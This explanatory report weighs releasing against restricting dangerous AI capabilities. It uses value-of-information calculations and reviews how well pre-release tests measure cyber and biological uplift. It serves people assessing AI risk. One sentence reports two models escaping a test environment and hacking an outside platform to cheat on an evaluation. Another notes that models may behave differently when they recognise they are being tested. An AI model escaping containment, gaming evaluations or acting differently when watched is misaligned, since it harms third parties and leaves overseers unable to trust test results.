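# Releasing or restricting dangerous AI capabilities when the evidence is incomplete

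## The choice between releasing and restricting

Companies that build the most capable AI models have to decide who may use each new model and for what. In some places governments also have a say. The decision is hard when a model's abilities are useful to attackers as well as to everyone else. A model that writes working code can also write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers can help someone plan an attack with a pathogen. Companies and governments usually have to decide before anyone knows how much harm the model would do in practice.

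Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was in this position in November 2026. It had launches planned, and holding them back meant keeping customers waiting. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for signs of harmful use. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Amodei called the delays costly, and he was writing eleven days after the company's stock-market debut, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes. (He also announced a six-week delay to the early training of the company's next model. Johnson attaches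 the six weeks to the release, but Scripps News keeps the two measures apart.)

Developers often cannot tell from tests whether a model is dangerous. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, records that several developers had this problem in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a released model, such as refusals, classifiers and account checks. Many developers also set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which their own policy requires stronger safeguards. Treating a model as past the threshold because tests cannot rule it out is called precautionary classification.

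### Five options

A developer with a finished model has roughly five choices, which differ in who gets to use the model and how much the developer can take back later.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Nobody, apart from the staff who test it | Everything except the lost time |
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Access, but not what the model has already done |
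| Vetted users | Outside people or organisations that the developer has chosen | Access, but not what those users have already done or learned |
| General release with safeguards | Any customer, through the developer's own service | Access, but not what any customer has already done or learned |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters | Nothing |

Closing a customer's account only prevents future use of the model. A customer who has already used it to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw. General release is therefore only partly reversible. The developer can still stop the harm from growing by closing accounts, which it cannot do once other people have copies of the weights.

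Keeping a model in-house doesn't remove its risks. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have been debating whether future frontier models should stay internal, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, which relays reporting based on more than two dozen sources. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. A recent case supports this. OpenAI has acknowledged that two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI platform, to cheat on an evaluation, without any customer misusing them. Anthropic limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

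Developers can also combine release and restriction. In September 2026, OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but give only a limited group of testers access to its full cybersecurity capabilities (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). OpenAI considered Astra much more capable at cyber tasks than its GPT-5.6 Sol (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). Restricted access includes limits on who can use a model and limits on which functions they can use.

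*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes such mixtures in terms of which group gets what style of access (such as querying or retraining the model) to which aspect of the model (such as its outputs, weights or training data). The paper cautions against the common picture of a single spectrum from closed to open, because it can suggest that each extra bit of access adds a proportional amount of usefulness or risk, and nobody has shown that it does. The five options are best read as familiar examples among many possible combinations. A developer can also move between them over time. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and makes a decision before each one.

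### Two ways to be wrong

A developer can release a model that turns out to be dangerous, or restrict one that turns out to be harmless. If the evidence stays the same, a stricter rule for release makes the first error less common and the second more common. Only better evidence or better safeguards can reduce both errors.

The harm from releasing a dangerous capability is mostly obvious, in the form of attacks that would otherwise have failed or that nobody would have tried. Kembery and colleagues add a less obvious harm. When people can download and share a model without oversight, decision-makers lose track of who is using it and how, which makes them worse at judging the next model.

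Restricting something harmless also hurts people, but the harm is harder to find than that of a break-in, which leaves a damaged company and a record of events. When nobody builds a medical tool because the person who would have built it had no access, there is no record of the loss. Kembery and colleagues count unbuilt applications among the harms of too much caution, along with a more unequal distribution of power over AI and slower safety research. Research slows because outside researchers need substantial access to study a model well. If today's models are fairly safe and later ones will not be, a developer that restricts today's may be making the later ones more dangerous by holding back that research.

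Others think developers lean too far towards release. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that mitigations are often too weak to rely on alone, so a plan for a model nearing an intolerable threshold must include refusing to release it. They want thresholds to include a safety margin for uncertainty. Google used a similar margin in 2025. It reported that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattack skills, thought that revisions within months might reach the critical level itself, and sped up its work on mitigations. Such a margin leads to fewer dangerous releases but more needless restrictions. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is and how likely the model is to be dangerous, which is especially hard to estimate.

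### Why the evidence is incomplete

The choice is difficult partly because a model's danger depends on more than the model itself. It depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have. Laboratory tests can show what a model does when a skilled tester prompts it, but uplift also depends on who is using the model, what else they could have used, and what obstacles they face.

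The risk of releasing a capability depends partly on who uses it. A model that explains a laboratory procedure may add nothing for a trained virologist but a good deal for a novice, though it may not help a novice who cannot get the materials. Bengio and colleagues report that it remains difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold novices back. In cybersecurity, the risk depends just as much on the defenders. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, an ability that helps whoever gets to the flaws first. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the potential for misuse in hacking or weapons work depends on the protections a developer builds and how it tests them.

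If attackers can already get the same help from rival models, releasing one more model adds little uplift, however capable it is. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is one chief executive's estimate, and he was using it to show that a six-week delay is substantial. If it is roughly right, a model's uplift could shrink a great deal within a year without any change to the model.

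Risks are easier to assess in older industries. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compares AI with nuclear power, where the American regulator quantifies the risk of a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor core, and with medicines, where trials measure effects on health indicators chosen in advance. A similar assessment of AI's role in weapons production would require knowing which steps a model can help with, for which weapons and which actors, by how much, and whether those actors could get around the safeguards or steal the weights. Writing in December 2024 about hypothetical future systems, Karnofsky pointed out that there were no past incidents to study or count. He suspected that well-grounded answers might not be available until systems that clearly pose the risk exist, by which time the risk may already be significant.

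AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Their 2026 report synthesizes research and does not recommend a particular policy, so it offers no rule for choosing between acting early and waiting.

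Karnofsky thinks mature risk management for AI could take decades, so he finds it unattractive to halt development or delay regulation until then. He proposes that companies adopt imperfect commitments early and revise them often, as they do with their products. (He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) He concedes that this approach suits companies better than legislatures, because every change to a law means a new political fight. It also leaves open whether to release or restrict a particular model now.

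### A running example

An invented case makes the trade-off exact. All its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model.

A developer has finished a model but does not know whether it is dangerous or benign. "Dangerous" means that general release, with the current safeguards, would give attackers enough uplift to cause serious harm. The model has a useful life of 12 months, and payoffs accrue evenly over that time, so six months of any option yields half its payoff. Payoffs are in arbitrary units and include everyone's gains and losses, including those of people who never use the model.

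| Illustrative payoff over 12 months | Model is benign | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| General release | +10 | −100 |
| Restricted access | +2 | +2 |

Restricted access earns +2 in both columns because the example assumes, unrealistically, that vetted users never misuse the model and that nobody steals it.

Write p for the prior probability that the model is dangerous, meaning the probability the developer assigns before it gathers any more evidence. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, with each payoff weighted by its probability. For general release this is

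10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p.

General release has an expected value of 10 − 110p, where p is the probability that the model is dangerous. Restricted access has an expected value of 2, whatever p is. The two are equal when 10 − 110p = 2, which gives p = 8/110, or about 7.3%. The developer does better to release only if p is below this break-even probability. If the developer puts the chance of danger at 20%, general release is worth 10 − 22 = −12, compared with 2 for restricted access, so restricting is much better even though the model is four times as likely to be benign as dangerous.

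The break-even point is low because releasing a dangerous model is a much larger error than restricting a benign one. Restricting a benign model forgoes 8 units (10 minus 2), while releasing a dangerous one leaves the world 102 units worse off than restricting it. With these illustrative payoffs, it is worth restricting up to about twelve benign models to keep one dangerous model from general release.

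The conclusion that restricting is better at a 20% chance of danger depends fairly little on the invented numbers. The loss from releasing a dangerous model would have to fall from 100 to 30 before releasing was as good as restricting. The break-even probability is more sensitive. If the loss is 1,000, it falls to about 0.8%, and a developer would need to be very sure a model was safe before releasing it. People who agree about the test results can therefore disagree about the release because they imagine disasters of different sizes.

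Doubt about the probability matters less than one might expect, at least for a single decision that the developer cannot revisit. If the developer finds 2% and 20% equally believable, it should act on the average, 11%, and restrict. There is a stronger case for the safety margins that Newman and colleagues want when the estimates are all biased in the same direction, because averaging does not correct a shared bias. This can happen, for instance, because testers tend to miss what determined attackers later find.

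Amodei rejects the view that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that developers can change the odds by how they build and guard their systems. He has a point, and the example can account for it because the 20% is the chance of danger given today's safeguards. If six weeks of work on classifiers reduced that chance to 5% (again an illustrative figure), general release would be worth 4.5, more than restriction. A developer can use a period of restriction to make the model safer, as Anthropic said it was doing, or to find out whether it was dangerous at all.

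The developer can use value-of-information reasoning to estimate how much another test would improve the expected outcome of its decision, and so whether the test is worth the delay. It can also act while still uncertain by using adaptive management, a method from natural-resource policy. It would monitor the results of the access it grants and revise that access under a plan made in advance.

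## When more evidence is worth its cost

A developer that is unsure about a model can run another test or pay for an outside study, but both take money and time. The value of information is the gain in expected outcome from learning something before deciding. It is measured in the same units as the payoffs, so the developer can compare it directly with the money and time required.

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, developed the method for business decisions, such as whether to accept a batch of purchased parts. They compared every experiment with a "null" experiment, in which the decision maker acts at once on what they already know. An experiment's value is the improvement over acting at once, and its net gain is that value minus its cost. Value and cost need not be measured in money. In one of their examples, a clinic director considering a new drug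 measures both the benefit of choosing well and the cost of further trials by the number of patients cured.

### A perfect test

It is easiest to begin with an ideal test that reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous. No such test exists, but no real test can be worth more, so its value is a ceiling. The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is

EVPI = E[maxₐ U(a, s)] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)]

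Here a is the action (release or restrict), s is the true state of the model (benign or dangerous), and U(a, s) is the payoff of that action in that state. E is the average over the states, weighted by their probabilities, and maxₐ means choosing the best action. The two terms apply E and maxₐ in different orders. In the first, the developer learns the state and then picks the best action for it, while in the second it must pick one action before knowing the state.

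Take the running example's illustrative payoffs (+10 or −100 for general release, +2 for restricted access) and a 20% chance of danger, at which the developer restricts and gets 2. With a perfect test it would release in the 80% of cases where the model is benign and restrict in the other 20%:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4

Perfect information is therefore worth 8.4 − 2 = 6.4.

Raiffa and Schlaifer get the same number another way. They define the opportunity loss of an action as the difference between its payoff and the payoff of the best action for the true state. Restricting a benign model has an opportunity loss of 8, and restricting a dangerous one has none, so the expected opportunity loss of restricting now is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. The value of perfect information always equals the expected opportunity loss of the best immediate decision. If a testing programme would cost more than 6.4 units,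 the developer can reject it regardless of its accuracy.

The loss of 100 doesn't affect this calculation, because a developer that would otherwise restrict the model wasn't going to make a dangerous release. Evidence helps that developer only by leading it to release a benign model. For a developer that would otherwise release the model, evidence helps by preventing a dangerous release, so the loss of 100 matters a great deal.

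### Tests that make mistakes

Real tests miss some dangerous models and raise false alarms about some benign ones. The expected value of sample information, or EVSI, covers these cases:

EVSI = E[maxₐ E[U(a, s) | x]] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)]

The new symbol x is the result of the test, and the vertical bar means "given". For each possible result, the developer updates its probability of danger and picks the best action. It then averages the payoffs, weighting each by how likely its result is, and subtracts the payoff it would expect without the test. It can do this before running the test, since it only needs to know how likely each result is and what it would do in response.

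Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of benign ones (again, illustrative figures). Imagine 1,000 models like this one, of which 200 are dangerous and 800 benign. The test clears 640 of the benign models and 20 of the dangerous ones. After a clear result, the chance of danger is therefore 20 in 660, or about 3%. This is below the break-even probability of 7.3%, so the developer releases, with an expected value of about 6.67. The test flags the other 340 models, 180 of them dangerous. After a flag, the chance of danger is about 53% and the developer restricts. The expected value with the test is

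0.66 × 6.67 + 0.34 × 2 = 5.08

The test is worth 5.08 − 2 = 3.08, a little under half the value of perfect information.

Now suppose the test catches only 60% of dangerous models and still clears 80% of benign ones. It clears 640 benign models and 80 dangerous ones, so a cleared model has an 80 in 720 chance of being dangerous, or about 11%. That is above 7.3%, so the developer restricts the model, as it also does after a flag. A clear result cuts the estimated chance of danger almost in half but doesn't change the decision. The test is therefore worth nothing here, and the developer shouldn't delay for it even if somebody else pays.

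The catch rate at which the test becomes useful is easy to find. If the developer releases after a clear result, it gains 8 units on each benign model that the test clears and loses 102 on each dangerous model that the test misses. With 80% of benign models cleared, the value of the test is

0.64 × 8 − 0.2 × 102 × (miss rate) = 5.12 − 20.4 × (miss rate)

A test that catches less than about 75% of dangerous models is useless here, and above that point each extra percentage point is worth about 0.2 units. False alarms matter less, since a test that catches 90% of dangerous models would have some value even if it cleared only a third of the benign ones. When improving its test, a developer with these payoffs should usually reduce misses first, even though it believes benign models are four times as common as dangerous ones.

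Evidence can help with a decision only if some possible result would change that decision. Before running a test, a developer can ask its staff which result would lead them to act differently. If nobody can name one, the test won't help with the release decision, though there may still be other reasons to run it, such as learning how to make the next model safer.

A test that fails this check alone may pass it when combined with another. Suppose the developer has two of the weak tests, each catching 60% of dangerous models, and their errors are independent. After two clear results, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 5.9%, low enough for release. If the developer releases only when both tests come back clear, together they are worth about 0.83, although neither is worth anything by itself. This depends on independence, because two tests that miss the same dangerous models are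 no better than one.

### Choosing what to find out

A developer usually has several things it could investigate, and the largest uncertainty may not be the most useful one to resolve. Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory", reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), shows this with a company bidding for a contract. The company does not know its cost of doing the work, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96, or about 0.28.

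Howard then asks how much the company should pay a clairvoyant. Learning its own cost would raise the expected profit by only 1/96. Learning the rival's bid would raise it by 27/96, doubling it. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of costs, yet the information is worth 27 times as much. Howard's explanation is that the company can do more with it. If it knows the rival's bid, it can bid just below it when the contract looks worth having and stay out when it does not. (Learning both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the two values added together, which is the same effect as with the two weak tests.)

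The bidding problem is invented, but *Which uncertainty?* (Runge, Converse and Lyons, 2011) applied the method to a real problem with whooping cranes. Since 2001, conservationists had been releasing captive-bred cranes to establish a migratory population in the eastern United States. The adults survived well but hardly reproduced. By spring 2009, only 3 of 41 nests with eggs had hatched chicks, and only one of those 3 had produced a young bird that could fly. Most of the others had failed because the parents abandoned them. The manager of the Wisconsin refuge where the cranes nested had to decide what to do without knowing why the parents were leaving.

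A panel of experts listed 34 possible explanations, kept the eight that seemed most credible and gave each a probability. They then predicted how well seven management strategies would work under each explanation. Runge and colleagues combined the predictions into a score from 0 to 1, with most of the weight on breeding success. Restoring meadows, to give the cranes more food, was the best strategy on average, with an expected score of 0.590. With perfect information about which explanation was true, the manager could expect a score of 0.707, a gain of 0.117, or about 20%.

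Three of the explanations show where this value came from.

| Explanation for the abandoned nests | Panel's probability | Best strategy if it is true | Score of restoring meadows if it is true | Share of the value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black flies harass the nesting birds | 29.1% | Stop taking eggs from nests that look abandoned (0.589) | 0.373 | 54% |
| The refuge has too little food | 22.8% | Restore meadows (0.992) | 0.992 | Under 1% |
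| People disturb the birds | 10.0% | Swap in eggs that are closer to hatching (0.740) | 0.363 | 32% |

The panel thought a food shortage on the refuge was more than twice as likely as human disturbance. But the manager would restore meadows anyway, so confirming a food shortage would not change his plan. If people were disturbing the birds, restoring meadows would be a poor choice, and he would gain a lot by finding out. Each share in the table is roughly the probability of the explanation multiplied by the improvement from switching to the best strategy for it. For human disturbance, that is 0.10 × (0.740 − 0.363), or about 0.038, which is 32% of 0.117.

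Runge and colleagues also calculated how much the manager would learn by trying each strategy and watching the outcome. Restoring meadows, the best strategy for the cranes in the short run, would teach him little about what was wrong with them. Killing the flies would teach him the most, over 60% of the value of perfect information, if he could measure the outcome very precisely. With ordinary measurement error, stopping egg collection would teach him more.

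These results depend on the panel's predictions. Strangely, the panel predicted that even if black flies were the cause, leaving eggs in the nests would work better than killing the flies. Runge and colleagues noticed this pattern in the predictions for breeding success and suggested that the experts may have been tired or may have misunderstood a question. This prediction affects the main result. If killing the flies, which the panel scored at 0.425, were the manager's best response to them, finding out whether flies were the cause would be worth about 0.015 instead of 0.063, and human disturbance would be the more important question.

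Identifying an important question doesn't guarantee an answer. *Prioritizing uncertainties to improve management of a reintroduction program* (2020) reports that the causes of the cranes' breeding failure were still substantially uncertain in 2015, after repeated rounds of management and learning, and recalculates the value of information.

A developer can do the same exercise with the factors that determine uplift. It may be unsure whether novices can follow the model's instructions, whether they could get the materials, and whether the model's safeguards would hold. For each question, it should ask what it would do if it knew the answer. If it would restrict the model's biology functions even after learning that materials were hard to get, it should not wait for a study of materials. A study of the safeguards may be more useful, even if the developer is fairly confident in them, because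 finding that they fail could lead it to cancel a planned release.

This rough version needs no formulas. *Qualitative value of information provides a transparent and repeatable method*, another conservation paper, argues that the full calculation may take more resources than people have early in a programme, and offers a simpler method for finding the uncertainties that matter.

### When nobody agrees on the inputs

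No one appears to have published an attempt to calculate EVPI or EVSI for an actual AI release. One likely obstacle is that the EVSI formula requires a test's miss rate, and measuring that directly would take a collection of models that everyone agreed were dangerous. The chance of danger and the size of the loss are also in dispute, and putting guesses into a formula can make the result look more reliable than it is.

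Raiffa and Schlaifer answered this kind of worry by arguing that people who refuse to write down probabilities and payoffs still use them, but without checking them, which makes their decisions "essentially arbitrary". This is a good reason to state the inputs, but they may still be wrong. A developer can at least find out how much the answer depends on them by repeating the calculation with different values. The table below varies the chance of danger, using the test that catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of benign ones. All the figures are illustrative.

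| Chance of danger before the test | Decision without the test | Value of perfect information | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5% | Release | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| 10% | Restrict | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 20% | Restrict | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| 30% | Restrict | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| 40% | Restrict | 4.8 | 0 |

The test is worth most to people who are close to the break-even probability, where the decision could easily go either way. For anyone between about 1.7% and 38.5%, the best plan is to release after a clear result and restrict after a flag. Outside that range, the result would not change the decision, since someone at 1% would release even after a flag and someone at 40% would restrict even after a clear result. Someone who puts the danger at 5% and someone who puts it at 30% disagree about what to do today, but they should agree to run the test, if it is cheap enough, and on what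 to do with the result.

A developer can therefore report break-even values and let readers supply their own point estimates. In the running example, it would say that release makes sense if the chance of danger is below 7.3%, and that at a 20% chance of danger the test must catch at least 75% of dangerous models. A critic can then dispute one claim at a time. Whether a test misses more than a quarter of dangerous models may still be hard to determine, but it is an easier question than whether a model is safe.

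Changing the assumed size of the loss is a bigger problem. At a loss of 1,000 units, the break-even probability is only about 0.8%, so the test that leaves a 3% chance of danger becomes worthless. A useful test would have to catch about 97.4% of dangerous models. With a large enough loss, no realistic test could justify release, and the whole calculation depends on the size of the loss, which nobody can measure. Reporting break-even values for several losses shows this dependence but does not remove it.

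A huge loss does not justify unlimited spending on evidence, though. In the running example, perfect information is worth at most 8 units, however terrible the disaster, because the developer can always restrict access, and doing so gives up at most 8. This limit assumes that restricted access is safe. If restricting could also end in disaster, evidence about the danger could be worth much more.

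The test can also add risk that its expected value doesn't show. Without the test, the developer in the example restricts the model and has no chance of releasing a dangerous one. With it, there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, the test misses the danger and the developer releases the model. Howard found something similar in a follow-up to the bidding problem. Learning the rival's bid doubled the company's expected profit but gave it a 1-in-16 chance of losing money, which it hadn't had before. A developer, or a government acting for the public, might reasonably refuse an average gain of 3.08 units that comes with a 2% chance of catastrophe. To represent that preference, the payoffs have to give the catastrophe more weight than its size alone would, which lowers the value of the test.

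The formulas also assume that the developer has listed all the possibilities. A graduate student in operations research, writing on the forum page *Value of Information*, calls this the "small world" assumption, under which the model of the problem is complete and unbiased. The assumption works badly when finding the options is harder than choosing between them. Runge and colleagues accept a version of this objection. If the truth lies between the listed explanations, their calculation may overstate the value of information, and if it lies far outside them, the calculation may understate it. With an AI release, the truth could lie between the example's two columns if the model is dangerous only to a few targets, or far outside them if it enables a kind of attack that nobody has thought to test for. Sensitivity analysis does not help with the second problem, because it only varies the numbers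 already in the calculation.

### Tests that the developer expects to pass

The developer usually chooses the tests, and it may want to release. If it chooses a test that every model passes, a clear result leaves the chance of danger at 20%, and the formula correctly gives the test a value of zero. The formula fails if the developer believes or claims that the test is better than it is. Suppose the developer says that its test catches 90% of dangerous models when the true figure is 60%. It will release after a clear result, and its expected value will be −1.04, compared with 2 if it had restricted without any test.

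Repeating a good test can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer runs the 90% test up to three times and releases the model as soon as one run comes back clear. If the runs' errors are independent, a dangerous model has a 27% chance of passing, up from 10% with a single run. The value of testing falls from 3.08 to about 0.82. If the developer allows a fourth run, it would do better not to test at all. An outsider who sees only the clear result can't tell how many runs came before it.

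A developer can guard against both problems by writing down, before any results arrive, which tests it will run, how many times it will run them, and what it will do after each possible result. Raiffa and Schlaifer's theory suggests that committing early need not lead to worse decisions. They describe two ways to analyse a decision. The decision maker can choose a complete strategy in advance, with an action for every possible result, or work out the best action for each result separately and use those answers to choose the experiment. They prove that both methods lead to the same course of action. A developer that plans honestly and foresees every result therefore loses nothing by committing early, and the commitment prevents a developer from reinterpreting a bad result if it is tempted to.

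Developers will not foresee every result. A test may uncover an ability that nobody expected, or a rival may release a similar model halfway through testing. Developers' release rules therefore need a provision for surprises, such as restricting the model until someone outside the release team has reviewed the new evidence. These rules also cannot correct an inflated estimate of a test's accuracy. If the test misses 40% of dangerous models but the rule is based on a miss rate of 10%, a developer can follow the rule exactly and still release a model that it should have held back. Developers therefore need evidence about the test's accuracy as well as about the model.

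## What tests before release can show

Evaluators can often tell whether a test is likely to overstate or understate a model's danger, but nobody can directly measure how often it misses a dangerous capability. Before release, a developer can use question sets, agent tasks, simulated network attacks, expert red-teaming and controlled trials with people, listed roughly from cheap and artificial to expensive and realistic. Models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which could distort the results of any of these tests.

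### Question sets and agent tasks

A question set measures what a model knows and whether it can solve short written problems. Developers can usually run one within hours, so they can check many versions of a model. Leading models already beat experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

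High scores on question sets probably overstate how much a model would help a novice. Experts write the questions in technical language, and an expert who reads the answers can spot a mistake or ask a better follow-up question, which a novice often can't do. A low score is more informative, because a model that fails the questions is unlikely to guide anybody through the work. Question sets are better at clearing weak models than at identifying dangerous ones. Once every new model scores well, the test flags all of them and can no longer change a release decision.

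In an agent task, the model gets a computer and a goal and works through many steps alone, typically for hours. In cybersecurity, this is usually a capture-the-flag exercise, where the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, began tracking models' cyber abilities in 2023 with chat-based questions and later added capture-the-flag exercises. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

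These exercises can overstate or understate a model's ability. Each one tests a skill in isolation, so a model that passes them may still fail at a real attack, which requires chaining many skills. They can understate ability because evaluators limit how much work the model may do. In one set of tasks, AISI allows 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that the model reads or writes) per task so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* When a model passes every task, the test can't show how far its ability exceeds the hardest one.

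### A simulated attack on a company

To test models on something closer to a real attack, AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A model has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, finishing in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

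A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

The simulated attack is easier than many real ones. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders are watching, and it is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The results may also understate the danger, because performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. An attacker who used more tokens might do better.

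The two sets of results also show that a test applies only to the version tested. The newer version had the same name as the old one, and Anthropic gave it to its partners too, according to The Decoder. A developer that tests one version and releases a later one may be releasing abilities it has never measured.

### What ten attempts can show

One success shows that a model can complete the attack, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for a result of 3 in 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes about one time in four. The jump from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence by itself that the newer version is better, though the completion of Cooling Tower is further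 evidence.

Repeated failure is even easier to misread. If a model's true success rate is p and its attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails all 30 independent attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of about 9.5%, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence. This limit comes from setting the probability of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for the success rate p, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the model failed all of only ten attempts, the rate could be as high as 26%. To exclude a rate of 1%, the developer would need 299 consecutive failures.

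A 10% success rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Thirty attempts would give about a 96% chance of at least one success, unless the failures alerted somebody. The rate also affects how many attempts the developer in the running example must run, because its test is useful only if it catches at least 75% of dangerous models (an illustrative figure, like the others in that example). Suppose a dangerous model would finish the simulated attack in 10% of attempts, and the developer flags any model that finishes at least once. Ten attempts would catch the dangerous model 65% of the time, which is too low. Fourteen would catch it 77% of the time.

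Running more attempts is an easy way to reduce sampling error, but it doesn't make the simulated network more realistic. A thousand attempts on one simulated network would give a precise success rate for that network, but might still give a poor estimate of the success rate on a bank's network.

### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from a model or break its safeguards. This measures what skilled and determined people can get out of it. Companies usually give outside testers days, seldom weeks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside testers often can only send the model requests and read its answers, and cannot examine its internal workings.

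Charnock and colleagues argue that more time and deeper access would reduce both kinds of error. Testers would miss fewer dangerous abilities and could rerun suspicious results before raising an alarm. A release decision needs evidence about both the model's abilities and its safeguards, and what testers can learn about each depends on which version they receive. If the safeguards are on, a refusal may hide an ability that an attacker could later unlock. Testing without safeguards can reveal that ability, but not whether the safeguards would hold.

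Experts can overestimate the danger to the public because they notice and correct mistakes that would defeat a novice. They can also underestimate it, since a few people working for a few days cannot try everything that many users will eventually try. Their findings may also be hard to turn into a probability of danger. For example, Anthropic's red-teamers found that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon. They also found that it made critical errors that would have prevented many people from succeeding, as The Stack reports.

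### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people the model, give similar people only the tools they already have, and compare the results. Anthropic has done this for planning, giving groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports these details and lists no such trial for six other AI companies.

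A planning trial is quick, but its groups are small, and it does not show whether anyone could carry out the plan. Hong and colleagues instead tested practical work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June and August 2025. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The models ran without the classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests.

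The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the language-model group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results looked better for the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the language-model group finished about six days earlier. The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. DNA assembly was the exception, since the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

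Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the measure they registered in advance.

The trial neither confirms nor rules out meaningful uplift. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so language models might make novices slightly less successful or might more than double their success rate. On the main measure, the results are compatible with the models raising completion from 6.6% to about 17%. There is also no agreement on how much uplift would count as meaningful.

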